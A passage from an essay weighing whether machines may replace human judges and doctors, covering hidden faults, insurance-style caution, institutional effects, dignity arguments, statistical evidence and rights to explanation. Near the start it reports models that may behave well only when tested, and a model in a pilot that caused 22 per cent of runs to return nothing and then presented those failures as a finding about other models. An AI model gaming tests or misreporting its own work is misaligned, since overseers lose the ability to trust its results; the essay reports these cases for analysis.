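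These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't measure how often commercial models would do the same. A simple bail formula can't have this fault, because it contains no representation of a grader. But if a model does have it, more testing of the same kind may not help, since the model would do well on the extra tests too.

Tests also favour work that is easy to mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and marked the results by the standard the group applies to its own staff. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding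 about those models, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the staff standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index but were 17 percentage points apart on the group's own tasks. Sentencing is more like the tasks that require judgment than like coding, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model would sentence. But the staff standard was demanding, and an average human judge might not meet an equivalent one.

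The choice of test cases also matters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several language models which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier studies. When one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen. For instance, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long each patient had waited. A hospital that tested the models only on the clear cases would have concluded that they shared the public's priorities.

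When the researchers also offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it regularly, but most models almost never did. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The training improved their predictions of people's choices by up to 19 percentage points when the coin flip was not available, but they still could not reliably predict when people would hesitate and choose the coin flip. More than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

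Interviews help explain why people are hard to imitate. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about similar choices. Ten gave a patient's characteristics uneven weight, for example by ignoring a characteristic until it passed some threshold. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six were unsure of their answers. Many computer models of moral preferences assume that people have stable preferences and that they add up points for each patient.

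A consequentialist might think the models were right to give more weight to years of life than the public did, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake. Dickerson and colleagues also used models that are now old, and their cases left out medical facts such as whether the kidney was compatible. The study is still good evidence that agreement in easy cases doesn't guarantee agreement in hard ones.

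Defenders of the machine can reply that researchers have rarely tested human judges this carefully, and have often found poor results when they did. But judges have a long record in real cases and their faults are familiar, while a new system's worst fault may be one that nobody has thought to test for.

### The asymmetry argument

This uncertainty leads to an argument for caution. A court that keeps its judges loses only the difference in accuracy if the machine is as good as its tests suggest, and it avoids a disaster if the machine has a serious hidden fault. Like insurance, keeping human judgment can be worthwhile even if the disaster probably won't happen.

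Let *q* be the probability of a serious hidden fault, *C* the loss from keeping the judges if the machine is sound, and *S* the harm that keeping them prevents if the machine is faulty. Keeping the judges is better when *q* × *S* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently when *q* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *S*). If *S* is nine times *C*, the court should keep its judges whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10 per cent.

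The argument fails when human errors do serious harm, because *C* is then no longer small. If Microsoft's results for emergency cases (80 per cent for the AI system, 47 per cent for the physicians) hold in practice, a hospital that keeps the physicians will make 33 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Even the risk of a hidden fault that would make the system wrong about every patient justifies keeping the physicians only if the hospital puts the probability of that fault above 41 per cent, assuming that all wrong diagnoses are equally bad.

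Flint, Michigan, is a real example of this loss. Huq reports that in 2018 community pressure led the city to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate.

Keeping human judgment as insurance against machine failure makes more sense when humans and machines perform similarly in tests and a failure would be hard to notice or undo. A court that sends people to prison for years based on contested moral judgments may meet both conditions, but an emergency department with too few specialists probably doesn't.

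### Effects on institutions

A machine could decide every case well and still make the courts work less well, because courts depend on people appearing and complying without being forced. Suppose a machine chooses which 700 defendants to release, and its better selection would lead to 20 fewer missed court dates than a judge's. If defendants respect the machine's decisions less, and this raises the share who miss court by three percentage points, that adds 21 missed dates and cancels the gain.

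The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own minor offences, such as speeding and littering, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than fear of punishment did. People's views of legitimacy depended more on fair treatment than on getting the result they wanted. Fair treatment, which researchers call *procedural justice*, included a chance to explain themselves and an official who seemed neutral and polite.

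In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accept that these attitudes and behaviour are correlated but find little evidence that fair treatment causes people to obey. People who already respect the law may be more likely both to obey it and to describe officials as fair. In a later experiment more favourable to Tyler's view, reported in *Reforming the Police through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), David Weisburd and colleagues trained police officers in three American cities to treat people fairly. Recorded crime in the areas they patrolled fell by 14 per cent relative to similar areas with untrained officers.

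None of this research compared human with machine decisions. A machine could be as neutral as any judge, and a court official could listen to the defendant before the machine decides. Tyler's findings therefore count in favour of human judges only if people would still regard the machine's decision as unfair treatment.

People may also lose skills they no longer use. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of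 the fall. Lost skill matters to outcomes when the software is unavailable or wrong, though regular practice without it might prevent much of the damage.

Judges also develop the law as they apply it. Huq notes that a machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal, whereas a human can work with a vague legal standard whose meaning changes over time. Language models can now apply vague standards too, as they did in the car-accident experiment, but models trained on old decisions might be slow to produce new legal ideas. Huq adds that human involvement can restrain the state by making its powers harder to use. If an army needs a person to approve each drone strike, it may carry out fewer strikes, which is a reason to keep the requirement if the war effort doesn't suffer.

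Huq responds to such arguments that other arrangements can often bring the same benefits. For example, a legislature could update the rules a machine applies without any human deciding individual cases. These arguments may still favour human deciders in particular institutions, but Huq thinks they depend too much on circumstances to give each person a right to a human decision.

People can correct a machine from outside only if someone can tell that it has gone wrong, and relying on a single machine can make this harder. If one algorithm had decided every bail case in New York by the same threshold, researchers could not have compared lenient judges with strict ones. By the time someone found a fault, the city might also have had too few experienced judges to take over. A court could reduce both dangers by sending a random sample of cases to human judges, which would take far fewer judges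 than deciding every case.

All four reasons for human judgment weaken as favourable evidence about a machine accumulates. Years of use across many kinds of case would show how often the machine misses a broken leg and whether it repeats its mistakes. This would give a court grounds to lower its estimate of *q*. The court would then need fewer experienced judges in reserve, and the public would have less cause to distrust its decisions. Public trust may grow much more slowly than the evidence, so this last reason could remain after the others have weakened.

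## Dignity and the duty to recognise the person judged

A long record of accurate decisions would resolve most outcome-based worries about a machine, but a defendant could still think that even an accurate sentence from it insults her. People usually express this complaint in terms of dignity.

Dignity once meant high rank, such as an aristocrat's or a senior churchman's. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held instead that every person has dignity, which is usually read as a worth that people don't have to earn and can't lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) calls this a revolution because it gave everyone the same claim to respect.

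The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. *Appraisal respect* is a high opinion of someone's character, which people can earn or lose. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to accept the limits it places on one's conduct. The fact might be that a tool is dangerous or that a woman holds public office. In arguments about dignity, the fact is that someone is a person, so everyone has an equal claim to this respect. A judge who thinks badly of a burglar's character still owes her recognition respect.

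Respect of this kind requires more than polite behaviour. A teenager who despises adults but charms a friend's parents to borrow their car is manipulating them.

### Insult and harm

Most wrongs are not attacks on anyone's dignity. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, gives the example of a thief who wrongs a woman but does not degrade her by taking her bicycle from a crowded rack. The theft would degrade her if she were disabled and the thief chose her custom-built bicycle to leave her stranded. Similarly, a robber who makes his victim kneel before shooting him adds a humiliation that is absent when a gun goes off in a struggle, although both victims die. Etinson concludes that dignity protects people's social standing, and that others violate it by humiliating or degrading them.

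The same act can be an insult or a kindness depending on the attitude behind it. Etinson borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which someone telephones a sick relative. The caller may be worried about her, or may hate her and enjoy hearing how weak she sounds. A call made out of hatred is an insult even if the relative never learns the caller's motive.

Etinson counts degradation as a kind of harm because it lowers a person's standing. But if "harm" means only the bad effects of a decision, such as a longer sentence or distress, a person can be insulted without being harmed. A complaint about dignity can therefore still apply in the strict equal-output case, because only the judge can have respected the defendant while deciding.

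### Susienka's argument

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a machine decision can deny someone recognition respect even when human experts agree with the verdict. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision cuts deep into someone's life, recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of it.
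3. A machine cannot bear the moral weight.
4. Therefore, a machine decision of this kind wrongs the person, even if it is correct.

Susienka's examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. To bear the moral weight of such a decision, someone must understand what it will mean for the affected person's life and endorse it as their own judgment. Susienka expects this to be emotionally difficult, and thinks we should worry about a judge who is unmoved by it.

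The dignity complaint applies even to decisions that go right, unlike the complaint about responsibility gaps. *Bearing the Moral Weight* says in its abstract that in some cases a non-human decision "would itself be an injustice".

To support the third premise, Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can reflect on themselves or share human vulnerability. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, also argue that chatbots imitate human speech without the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between people requires. If so, a machine that prints a compassionate message with the sentence it imposes is much like the charming teenager, except that it has no attitude to hide.

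The conclusion also depends on nobody else bearing the weight, which is true of machine decisions by definition.

### The duties of judges and doctors

Susienka focuses on cases in which a particular human already has duties to the person concerned. Doctors owe care to their patients, and judges owe justice and respect to the defendants in their courtrooms. When a driverless car injures a stranger, it may be unclear who should have taken responsibility, but a patient can usually name her doctor. Doctors and judges also normally have time to think, so the need for speed does not excuse handing the decision to a machine.

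Role duties give Susienka a second argument, which would apply even if machines became capable of bearing moral weight. Humans might still not be permitted to pass their obligations to something outside the relationship. If a father pays a stranger to visit his daughter in hospital, the stranger may be better company, but the daughter can still complain that her father did not come.

Judges, however, are more replaceable than fathers. A court can transfer a case from one judge to another without wronging the defendant, so her claim is on whoever holds the office. If a legislature abolished the office and gave its work to a machine, no judge would be neglecting a duty to the defendant. Susienka would have to argue that the state owes defendants a human judge, which the duties of existing judges can't establish. Susienka would therefore have to rely on the claim that recognition respect itself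 requires a human to bear the weight of the judgment.

Because the argument emphasises roles, it is also weaker for some high-stakes decisions. An employer choosing among strangers lacks the kind of existing relationship that a doctor has with a patient. Susienka mentions the duties that citizens have to one another, but a duty to read each job application personally is harder to derive from these.

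### Whether dignity requires a human decider

Huq doubts that an appeal to dignity can settle anything until a fuller moral theory defines the word. A survey of United States Supreme Court opinions found that the justices used it in five senses, including equality, liberty and the status of institutions. The choice of sense matters here because it can determine whether dignity supports a human or a machine decider. If dignity means liberty, for example, a defendant could cite it in favour of a machine that jails fewer people.

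Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, try to refute sceptics about dignity by asking whether such a sceptic could rationally consent to being beheaded for having a certain skin colour. The sceptic will say no, and Hanna and Kazim argue that any sincere reason for refusing appeals to the sceptic's own dignity. But the sceptic might simply want to stay alive. Even if the argument worked, it would not show that a court violates anyone's dignity by using a machine.

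Susienka has a better answer to Huq, because recognition respect gives dignity a definite content. But Darwall's definition requires only that people give proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, not that they do so afresh in every case. Legislators seem to do it in advance when they ban torture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that laws and institutions can express respect or disrespect. The people who set up a sentencing machine could similarly forbid degrading punishments and require strong evidence before it sends anyone to prison.

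Susienka replies that treating everyone alike is not the same as recognising them. A defendant needs a judge to see her as a moral equal in a vulnerable position. Nobody bears the responsibility if it is spread so thinly across many legislators, engineers and officials that none of them feels it.

This has some intuitive support. An army could tell parents of their son's death by automated text message. The message might be as accurate as what an officer would say at the door, but most people would find it disrespectful. But the example only supports having a person deliver the news. A court could have a machine choose the sentence and a judge explain it to the defendant in person. To rule this out, Susienka must show that people are entitled to recognition from whoever makes the decision, not just from whoever delivers it. The best reason to think so is that the decision determines what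 happens to the defendant, and a messenger with no say in it can only offer her sympathy.

### Hurried, hostile and indifferent officials

Huq's second reply is that human decision-makers can be degrading too. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in a few minutes. The person must let a powerful stranger examine her faults, often in public, and the stranger may dislike her or be prejudiced. An impersonal machine would spare her this, so Huq thinks it may often protect dignity better than a human would.

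Even on Susienka's own account, a defendant may have a worse complaint about a hostile judge than about a machine. A judge who despises a defendant because of her race insults her, whereas a machine only fails to recognise her. The judge's contempt is a failure of respect whether or not she feels it, so the point holds even if Huq is describing how people feel and Susienka is describing what they are owed.

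A closer comparison is an indifferent judge who reads out the correct sentence while thinking about lunch. Nobody has borne the moral weight of the decision, so the defendant has lost the same thing she would have lost with a machine. The judge could have done better and is to blame, but this doesn't give the defendant any more recognition. Physical distance may have a similar effect. Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self* cites evidence that pilots who operate armed drones by video from thousands of miles away become morally disengaged.

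Susienka's argument therefore favours only attentive human deciders. Human judges at least make recognition possible, but the value of that possibility depends on how often they provide it, and it has little value in a court that gives each defendant four minutes.

When a machine sentences a defendant, any insult to her must come from the people who decided to use it, because the machine has no attitude towards her. Etinson notes that a government shows disregard for disabled people if it fails to make public buildings accessible, even if nobody meant to exclude them. A court that used machines only for defendants too poor to hire a lawyer would show similar disregard. But a court that adopted a machine because its judges were jailing too many harmless people would be acting out of concern for defendants.

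Susienka could say that concern for defendants in general is not the same as attention to this defendant. That is fair, but her complaint would then be that this attention is missing, which is less serious than a complaint of contempt.

Huq also suggests that the feeling of insult may fade, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children. Some insults, such as rude gestures, depend on convention and would disappear if the convention changed. Susienka's complaint would remain, because it depends on what machines can do, not on how people regard them.

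### Officials who adopt the machine's verdict

A court might try to combine a machine's accuracy with a human's recognition by asking a judge to adopt the machine's decision. Susienka thinks an official who merely reports a machine's conclusion does not bear its moral weight, and doubts that signing the paperwork changes this. But nothing in the argument requires the judge to be the first to think of the sentence. Suppose a judge reads the burglar's file, considers what three years in prison will do to her, agrees that three years is right and tells her so. The judgment is then the judge's own, even though a machine proposed the sentence.

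A judge can sincerely agree with a machine's sentence only if she is free to disagree with it. If she must pronounce whatever sentence the machine produces, she can still look the defendant in the eye, but she can't endorse a sentence she believes is wrong. Judges face the same problem under mandatory sentencing laws, and anyone who accepts those laws already accepts that some defendants will go without this kind of recognition.

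If judges are allowed to overrule the machine, some will do so badly, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. Recognition can then reduce accuracy. Susienka worries instead that officials will hardly ever overrule the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such officials can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

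### The Kantian objection

Kant's best-known principle about dignity is that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. He holds that people have dignity rather than a price, so nothing of equal value can replace them. Hanna and Kazim draw on ideas like these to derive an absolute ban on treating anyone as a mere means or a mere thing. An opponent of machine decisions can add that a machine can only handle people as things.

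Ulgen makes a related objection to the algorithms that set school grades during the Covid-19 pandemic. Students in Britain and elsewhere in Europe could not sit their exams, so authorities used algorithms to estimate grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen argues that this reduced students to "mere statistics", without any human judgment of the individual. However, the grades were also unfair, and students would have had reason to object to that even if a person had set them, so the example does not isolate the objection to machine judgment.

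The charge of using someone as a mere means doesn't apply to every machine decision. It is normal to use people as means, as customers do when they buy bread from a baker. A court would use a burglar as a mere means if it gave her more prison than she deserved to frighten others, but a human judge can do that as easily as a machine. If the machine bases the sentence on her own crime, it is hard to see whose purposes she is being used to serve.

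More plausibly, the machine treats the person judged as a thing, because it doesn't understand that the file is about a person. But Kant's principle applies to the people who run the court, and they can treat her as a person in other ways, such as by inviting her to dispute the evidence and letting her appeal.

Hanna and Kazim's own test also allows some machine decisions. They hold that nobody could rationally consent to being treated as a mere thing. An innocent defendant could rationally consent to being judged by a machine that was less likely than a judge to convict her, so by their test, being judged by the machine would not amount to being treated as a mere thing.

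### The decider's own dignity

Kant's principle covers humanity in oneself as well as in others, so people can fail to respect their own dignity. Susienka also claims that people do this when they hand over their most serious decisions to machines.

Susienka relies on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies begin to fail when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". If AI systems inferred our wishes from data and acted for us, we might come to think we have nothing to contribute. Judges could lose a similar sense of responsibility. A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has to ask whether the law is just, while a machine could apply it correctly for years without anyone having to consider whether it is just.

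In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword argues that humans express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and worries that a culture of reliance on smart machines might erode the conditions in which people learn to make such choices. Brownsword would allow the technology but recommends that international agencies monitor its effects and that national commissions help each society agree on terms for its use.

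Most of this argument concerns what reliance on machines would do to people, so it is an outcome-based reason and does not apply in the strict equal-output case. The duty-based part is the claim that handing over such a decision is unworthy in itself. This is doubtful as a general rule. If a judge knows that she is harsher when tired and gives her afternoon cases to a more reliable machine, she seems to be taking her responsibilities seriously. By Brownsword's definition, she may even be expressing her dignity, because she is freely choosing what she thinks is right.

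Keeping human judges for the judges' own sake is also objectionable. If a machine would be less likely to jail an innocent defendant, a court that refused to use it in order to preserve the judge's moral character would be risking the defendant's freedom for the judge's benefit. That comes close to using the defendant merely as a means. The judge's dignity can strengthen an argument based on what the defendant is owed, but it is a weak argument on its own.

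### Defendants who prefer the machine

Susienka's argument gives a pro tanto reason for a human decision, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. A society might reasonably choose machine decisions when the alternative is a long delay, although that choice would also encourage it to stop hiring and training people for the work. The argument applies only to some high-stakes cases. Susienka leaves the selection of those cases to public deliberation and expects them to concern people's liberty, health and relationships.

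Susienka also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and doesn't think others should stop them from having one. If a court owes the defendant recognition, she can presumably waive it, and a machine decision would then not wrong her. The argument would therefore support her right to insist on a human judge, but not a duty on the court to impose one on her.

A stricter Kantian might say that nobody can waive a demand of dignity, even when the dignity is their own. A court that agreed would have to send a defendant to a human judge against her will, even if human judges had repeatedly mistreated her, and it is hard to see how that would show respect for her.

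She could prefer the machine and still value recognition. If the only judges available are prejudiced, she is choosing between a machine that can't recognise her and a human who probably won't. Susienka makes a similar point about a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks people should respond to such results by asking why they trust each other so little, and should repair their institutions before handing them over to AI. That is a good reason to reform the courts, but reform would come too late for a defendant whose trial is next week.

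## The duty to consider a person's own case and give reasons

A defendant who would rather face a machine than a prejudiced judge still expects a decision based on her own case. People often complain that a machine treated them as a number. They may mean that it judged them by statistics about other people, ignored facts about them, or gave them no reasons. These failings can occur separately. For example, a bank might refuse a woman a loan because most borrowers in her town default, and explain this to her in full. A judge might study a defendant's whole file and then sentence him without giving reasons.

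### Statistics about other people

The standard example is the gatecrasher, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. Nobody issued tickets or saw who climbed the fence, and the organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission. A civil court normally finds against a defendant if the claim is more likely to be true than false. The probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1 per cent, so it seems he should lose. Yet most people think it would be wrong to hold him liable on that evidence alone.

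The number of mistakes can't explain why. If the organiser sued everyone, the court would wrong the 499 people who had paid by finding everyone liable, but it would make 501 mistakes by rejecting every claim. Perhaps making someone pay twice is worse than letting someone in free, but the unease remains when the probability of guilt is much higher. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines two men who independently shoot at an enemy, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice fired it is 95 per cent, but Thomson expects her readers to be uncomfortable about convicting him of murder.

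Her explanation is that the court lacks *individualised* evidence, meaning evidence with the right kind of causal connection to what the defendant did. If a witness had seen the defendant climb the fence, his climbing would explain why the witness remembered it. The attendance figures have no such connection to him, and they would be the same if he were one of the 499 who paid.

Thomson thinks this matters because a verdict can be true and still unjust. A jury that convicted by tossing a coin would wrong even a guilty defendant, because its verdict would be true only by luck. Tice's jury has good reason to think him guilty, but it too would be right only by luck. Individualised evidence removes the luck by providing what she calls a guarantee. She accepts that such evidence can be less reliable than statistics, as eyewitness testimony sometimes is. If she is right, a court owes defendants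 individualised evidence even when it could make fewer mistakes without it.

A rival explanation uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if the court would not have found against the defendant had he been innocent. An honest witness's testimony is usually sensitive, because she wouldn't have reported a climb that never happened. The attendance figures aren't, because they count equally against a spectator who paid. If courts relied on these figures, people would also have less reason to buy a ticket, because it would not protect them from a lawsuit.

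*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both explanations, and objects that both imply an innocent person can't be convicted unless someone is at fault. If a convicted man is innocent, his guilt can't have caused the evidence against him, and the evidence wasn't sensitive to his innocence, since it led the court to convict him anyway. On either explanation, the court must have used the wrong kind of evidence, however careful it was. Thomson has an answer to this objection, because she requires only that jurors be sure enough that they have a guarantee, and careful jurors can be mistaken about that.

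Both explanations concern the evidence, whether a person or a machine weighs it. Human judges generalise all the time, for instance when they distrust a witness because he was drunk. Thomson accepts that all evidence may rest on statistics, but replies that statistics can help to establish a causal link in the particular case. Statistics are sometimes individualised evidence themselves. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce is very different from that of the local population, this may be because the firm discriminates, which would also explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

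By this standard, a machine can do better than a judge. A bail algorithm that uses a defendant's own missed court dates relies on evidence that may share a cause, such as a drinking problem, with her future conduct. A judge who jails her because people from her neighbourhood tend to abscond has much weaker grounds for a conclusion about her.

Some critics go further and wrongly claim that a probability has no bearing on any individual. Thomson quotes a 1902 Maine ruling that the odds on a throw of dice are "no evidence whatever" of how a particular throw landed. But a probability measures how confident one should be given certain facts, and those facts can bear on a single person. Anyone offered an even bet on the spectator should bet that he didn't pay. A patient who learns that an operation kills one in ten people with her condition has learned something about her own danger.

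What is true is that the probability depends on which facts went into it. Suppose that the organiser did issue tickets, that 80 per cent of the people who paid kept their stubs, and that 5 per cent of the gatecrashers picked one up from the ground. If the defendant produces a stub, the probability that he didn't pay falls from 50.1 per cent to about 6 per cent:

(0.501 × 0.05) / (0.501 × 0.05 + 0.499 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06

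If the court refused to look at the stub, 50.1 per cent would still be the right figure for the facts it had used, but the spectator would complain that the court had ignored his evidence.

### Facts about the person

Automated systems have often left out facts because they had no way to record them. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that a lending system can't consider whether an applicant is a student if it doesn't collect that information, however much it matters.

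*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Behrends, Basl and Grant, 2023) argues that deciders have *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about. Epistemic duties concern what the decider believes about a person and on what evidence, while practical duties concern how the decider uses those beliefs to decide. For example, a parole board would breach an epistemic duty if it never read a medical report showing that a prisoner can no longer walk. It would breach a practical duty if it read and believed the report but gave it no weight.

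This offers a reason to care how a system works even if it is accurate. Accuracy is only one element of the epistemic part. *What we owe to decision-subjects* also covers evidence that a decider had but ignored, and evidence that is morally inadmissible. A parole board might predict reoffending slightly better if it used prisoners' race, but a prisoner could still object.

The main target is opaque systems, which even their designers may not understand. Defenders of transparency have struggled to define it. In an earlier talk, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) replied that one should work out what consideration a decider owes someone before defining transparency. One can then ask what kind and degree of transparency would provide that consideration.

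Starting from the duties also helps answer the charge that it is a double standard to demand transparency from machines when human minds are just as hard to see into. The duties apply to every decision-maker, so a board member who never considered the medical report has failed the prisoner as much as a machine that could not read it. The duties do not always rule out an opaque system, either. Behrends and colleagues treat a breach as a strong reason against using one, so a large gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

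Considering every fact about every person would be impossibly slow, so the duties need a limit. Every rule that software derives from data is wrong for some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose that deciders should take more care as the risk of harm rises. A cursory check is enough when little is at stake, but when the harm could be serious, the decider should presume that the person is an exception and impose the harm only after becoming sufficiently confident that she isn't. The person doesn't have to prove that the rule got her case wrong.

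Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to consider how far a rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm could follow. A judge who looks only at expected loss can easily miss the uncertainty. Suppose a judge's best estimate is that each of two defendants has a 58 per cent chance of missing court. One estimate comes from 10,000 similar people, of whom 5,800 missed court, and the other from 12 people, of whom seven did. The true rate for people like the first defendant is almost certainly between 56 and 60 per cent, but for people like the second it could easily be 30 or 80 per cent. The expected loss from jailing either defendant is the same, but a judge who respected the right to be an exception would look further into the second case before jailing that defendant.

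The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a rule made by people, not machines, in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). It rejected mandatory death sentences, which state legislators had written into law, because a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan also grant that people, like software, rely on averages.

The presumption works less well when caution towards one person endangers others, as when a court presumes that a dangerous defendant is an exception and releases him. The right is therefore easier to defend in decisions to punish someone or refuse them welfare than in decisions about bail.

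*Owning Decisions* reports Reuben Binns's argument that only human judgment can serve *individual justice*, which respects the particulars of each case. His claim was more plausible when software could read only the fixed boxes on a form. A language model can read a letter in which an applicant explains that she is a student. But hearing someone also requires responding to what she says in the right way.

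A hearing is unfair if nothing could change the judge's mind, but a judge who always sides with the better advocate isn't exercising her own judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how legal arguments affect language models' decisions. Four language models wrote arguments for each side of 15 appeals that had divided the judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. The models acting as advocates were assigned sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

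The advocate's skill made a difference in all 20 set-ups. Depending on the set-up, stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of cases. The models can therefore be persuaded, as a fair hearing requires. But a litigant with the weakest advocate would lose to one with the strongest about nine times in ten before the most easily swayed model, whichever side she was on. A low figure isn't always better, because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones will also produce one, and Suttle and Lillis found signs of this in some models. Good advocates sway human judges too, which is partly why litigants pay for them.

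### Reasons and explanations

Someone whose case received full consideration may still not know why she lost. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions owe people explanations because people need them for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this, because nobody tells him the charge against him or how the court works.

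Vredenburgh argues first that people have an important interest in self-advocacy wherever they can't avoid an institution's power over them, second that they can't protect that interest without explanations, and third that the burden of giving explanations is tolerable. To support the second claim, Vredenburgh cites the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down by several employers for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognized this as possible discrimination and complained to the regulator, but most applicants with the same clue would not have known what to do with it.

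The right to an explanation is a duty-based reason, although explanations are also useful. Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what institutions may do, so a welfare office couldn't withhold explanations just because its results would be slightly better overall without them. The right also applies to human bureaucracies, which can be as hard to understand as algorithms.

Vredenburgh has in mind a general explanation of the rules and the reasons for them, with advice on what people usually need to do to satisfy them. It needn't trace every step by which a computer reached a particular result. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows why this can be enough. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when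 she had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Once the public knew the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without an explanation of their individual notices. Vredenburgh adds a right to free expert help for people who can't use such information on their own.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh's general explanations avoid some of the difficulty, though a simple account of a complicated system can be misleading. Vredenburgh would forbid a high-stakes system that imposes harms or distributes entitlements if it was too opaque for people to learn how to comply. Judging the system only by its outcomes would leave a person unable to challenge a mistake in her own case.

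*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) found that language models can give a true explanation for a refusal that still fails the person who receives it. In one example, an American family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies them, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. If they reduce their assets and reapply, they will be refused again because of the home.

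The study covered 20 models and seven sets of rules, for matters such as food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, the leading commercial models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, whereas some smaller models failed in more than half. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve. However, an explanation could pass without identifying the change that would reverse the decision.

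### The opacity of human minds

Huq points out that human minds are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, similarly suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are and therefore hold machines to an unrealistic standard. The war-crimes experiment supports this view, since sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' votes but appeared in none of their written reasons.

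Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. Posner and Saran seem to apply a higher standard to AI judges. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting an AI judge that faithfully copied human judges, because it would let sympathy influence its decisions and then write opinions that cited only the law. But if it is wrong for a machine to conceal the reasons for a decision, it is also wrong for a human judge to do so.

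A better reason to ask more of machines is that courts can find out more about how they decide. A court can give a machine the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge, and so find out whether a defendant's remorse affected the sentence. The machine's own written reasons are no substitute for this test. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's final verdict occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it.

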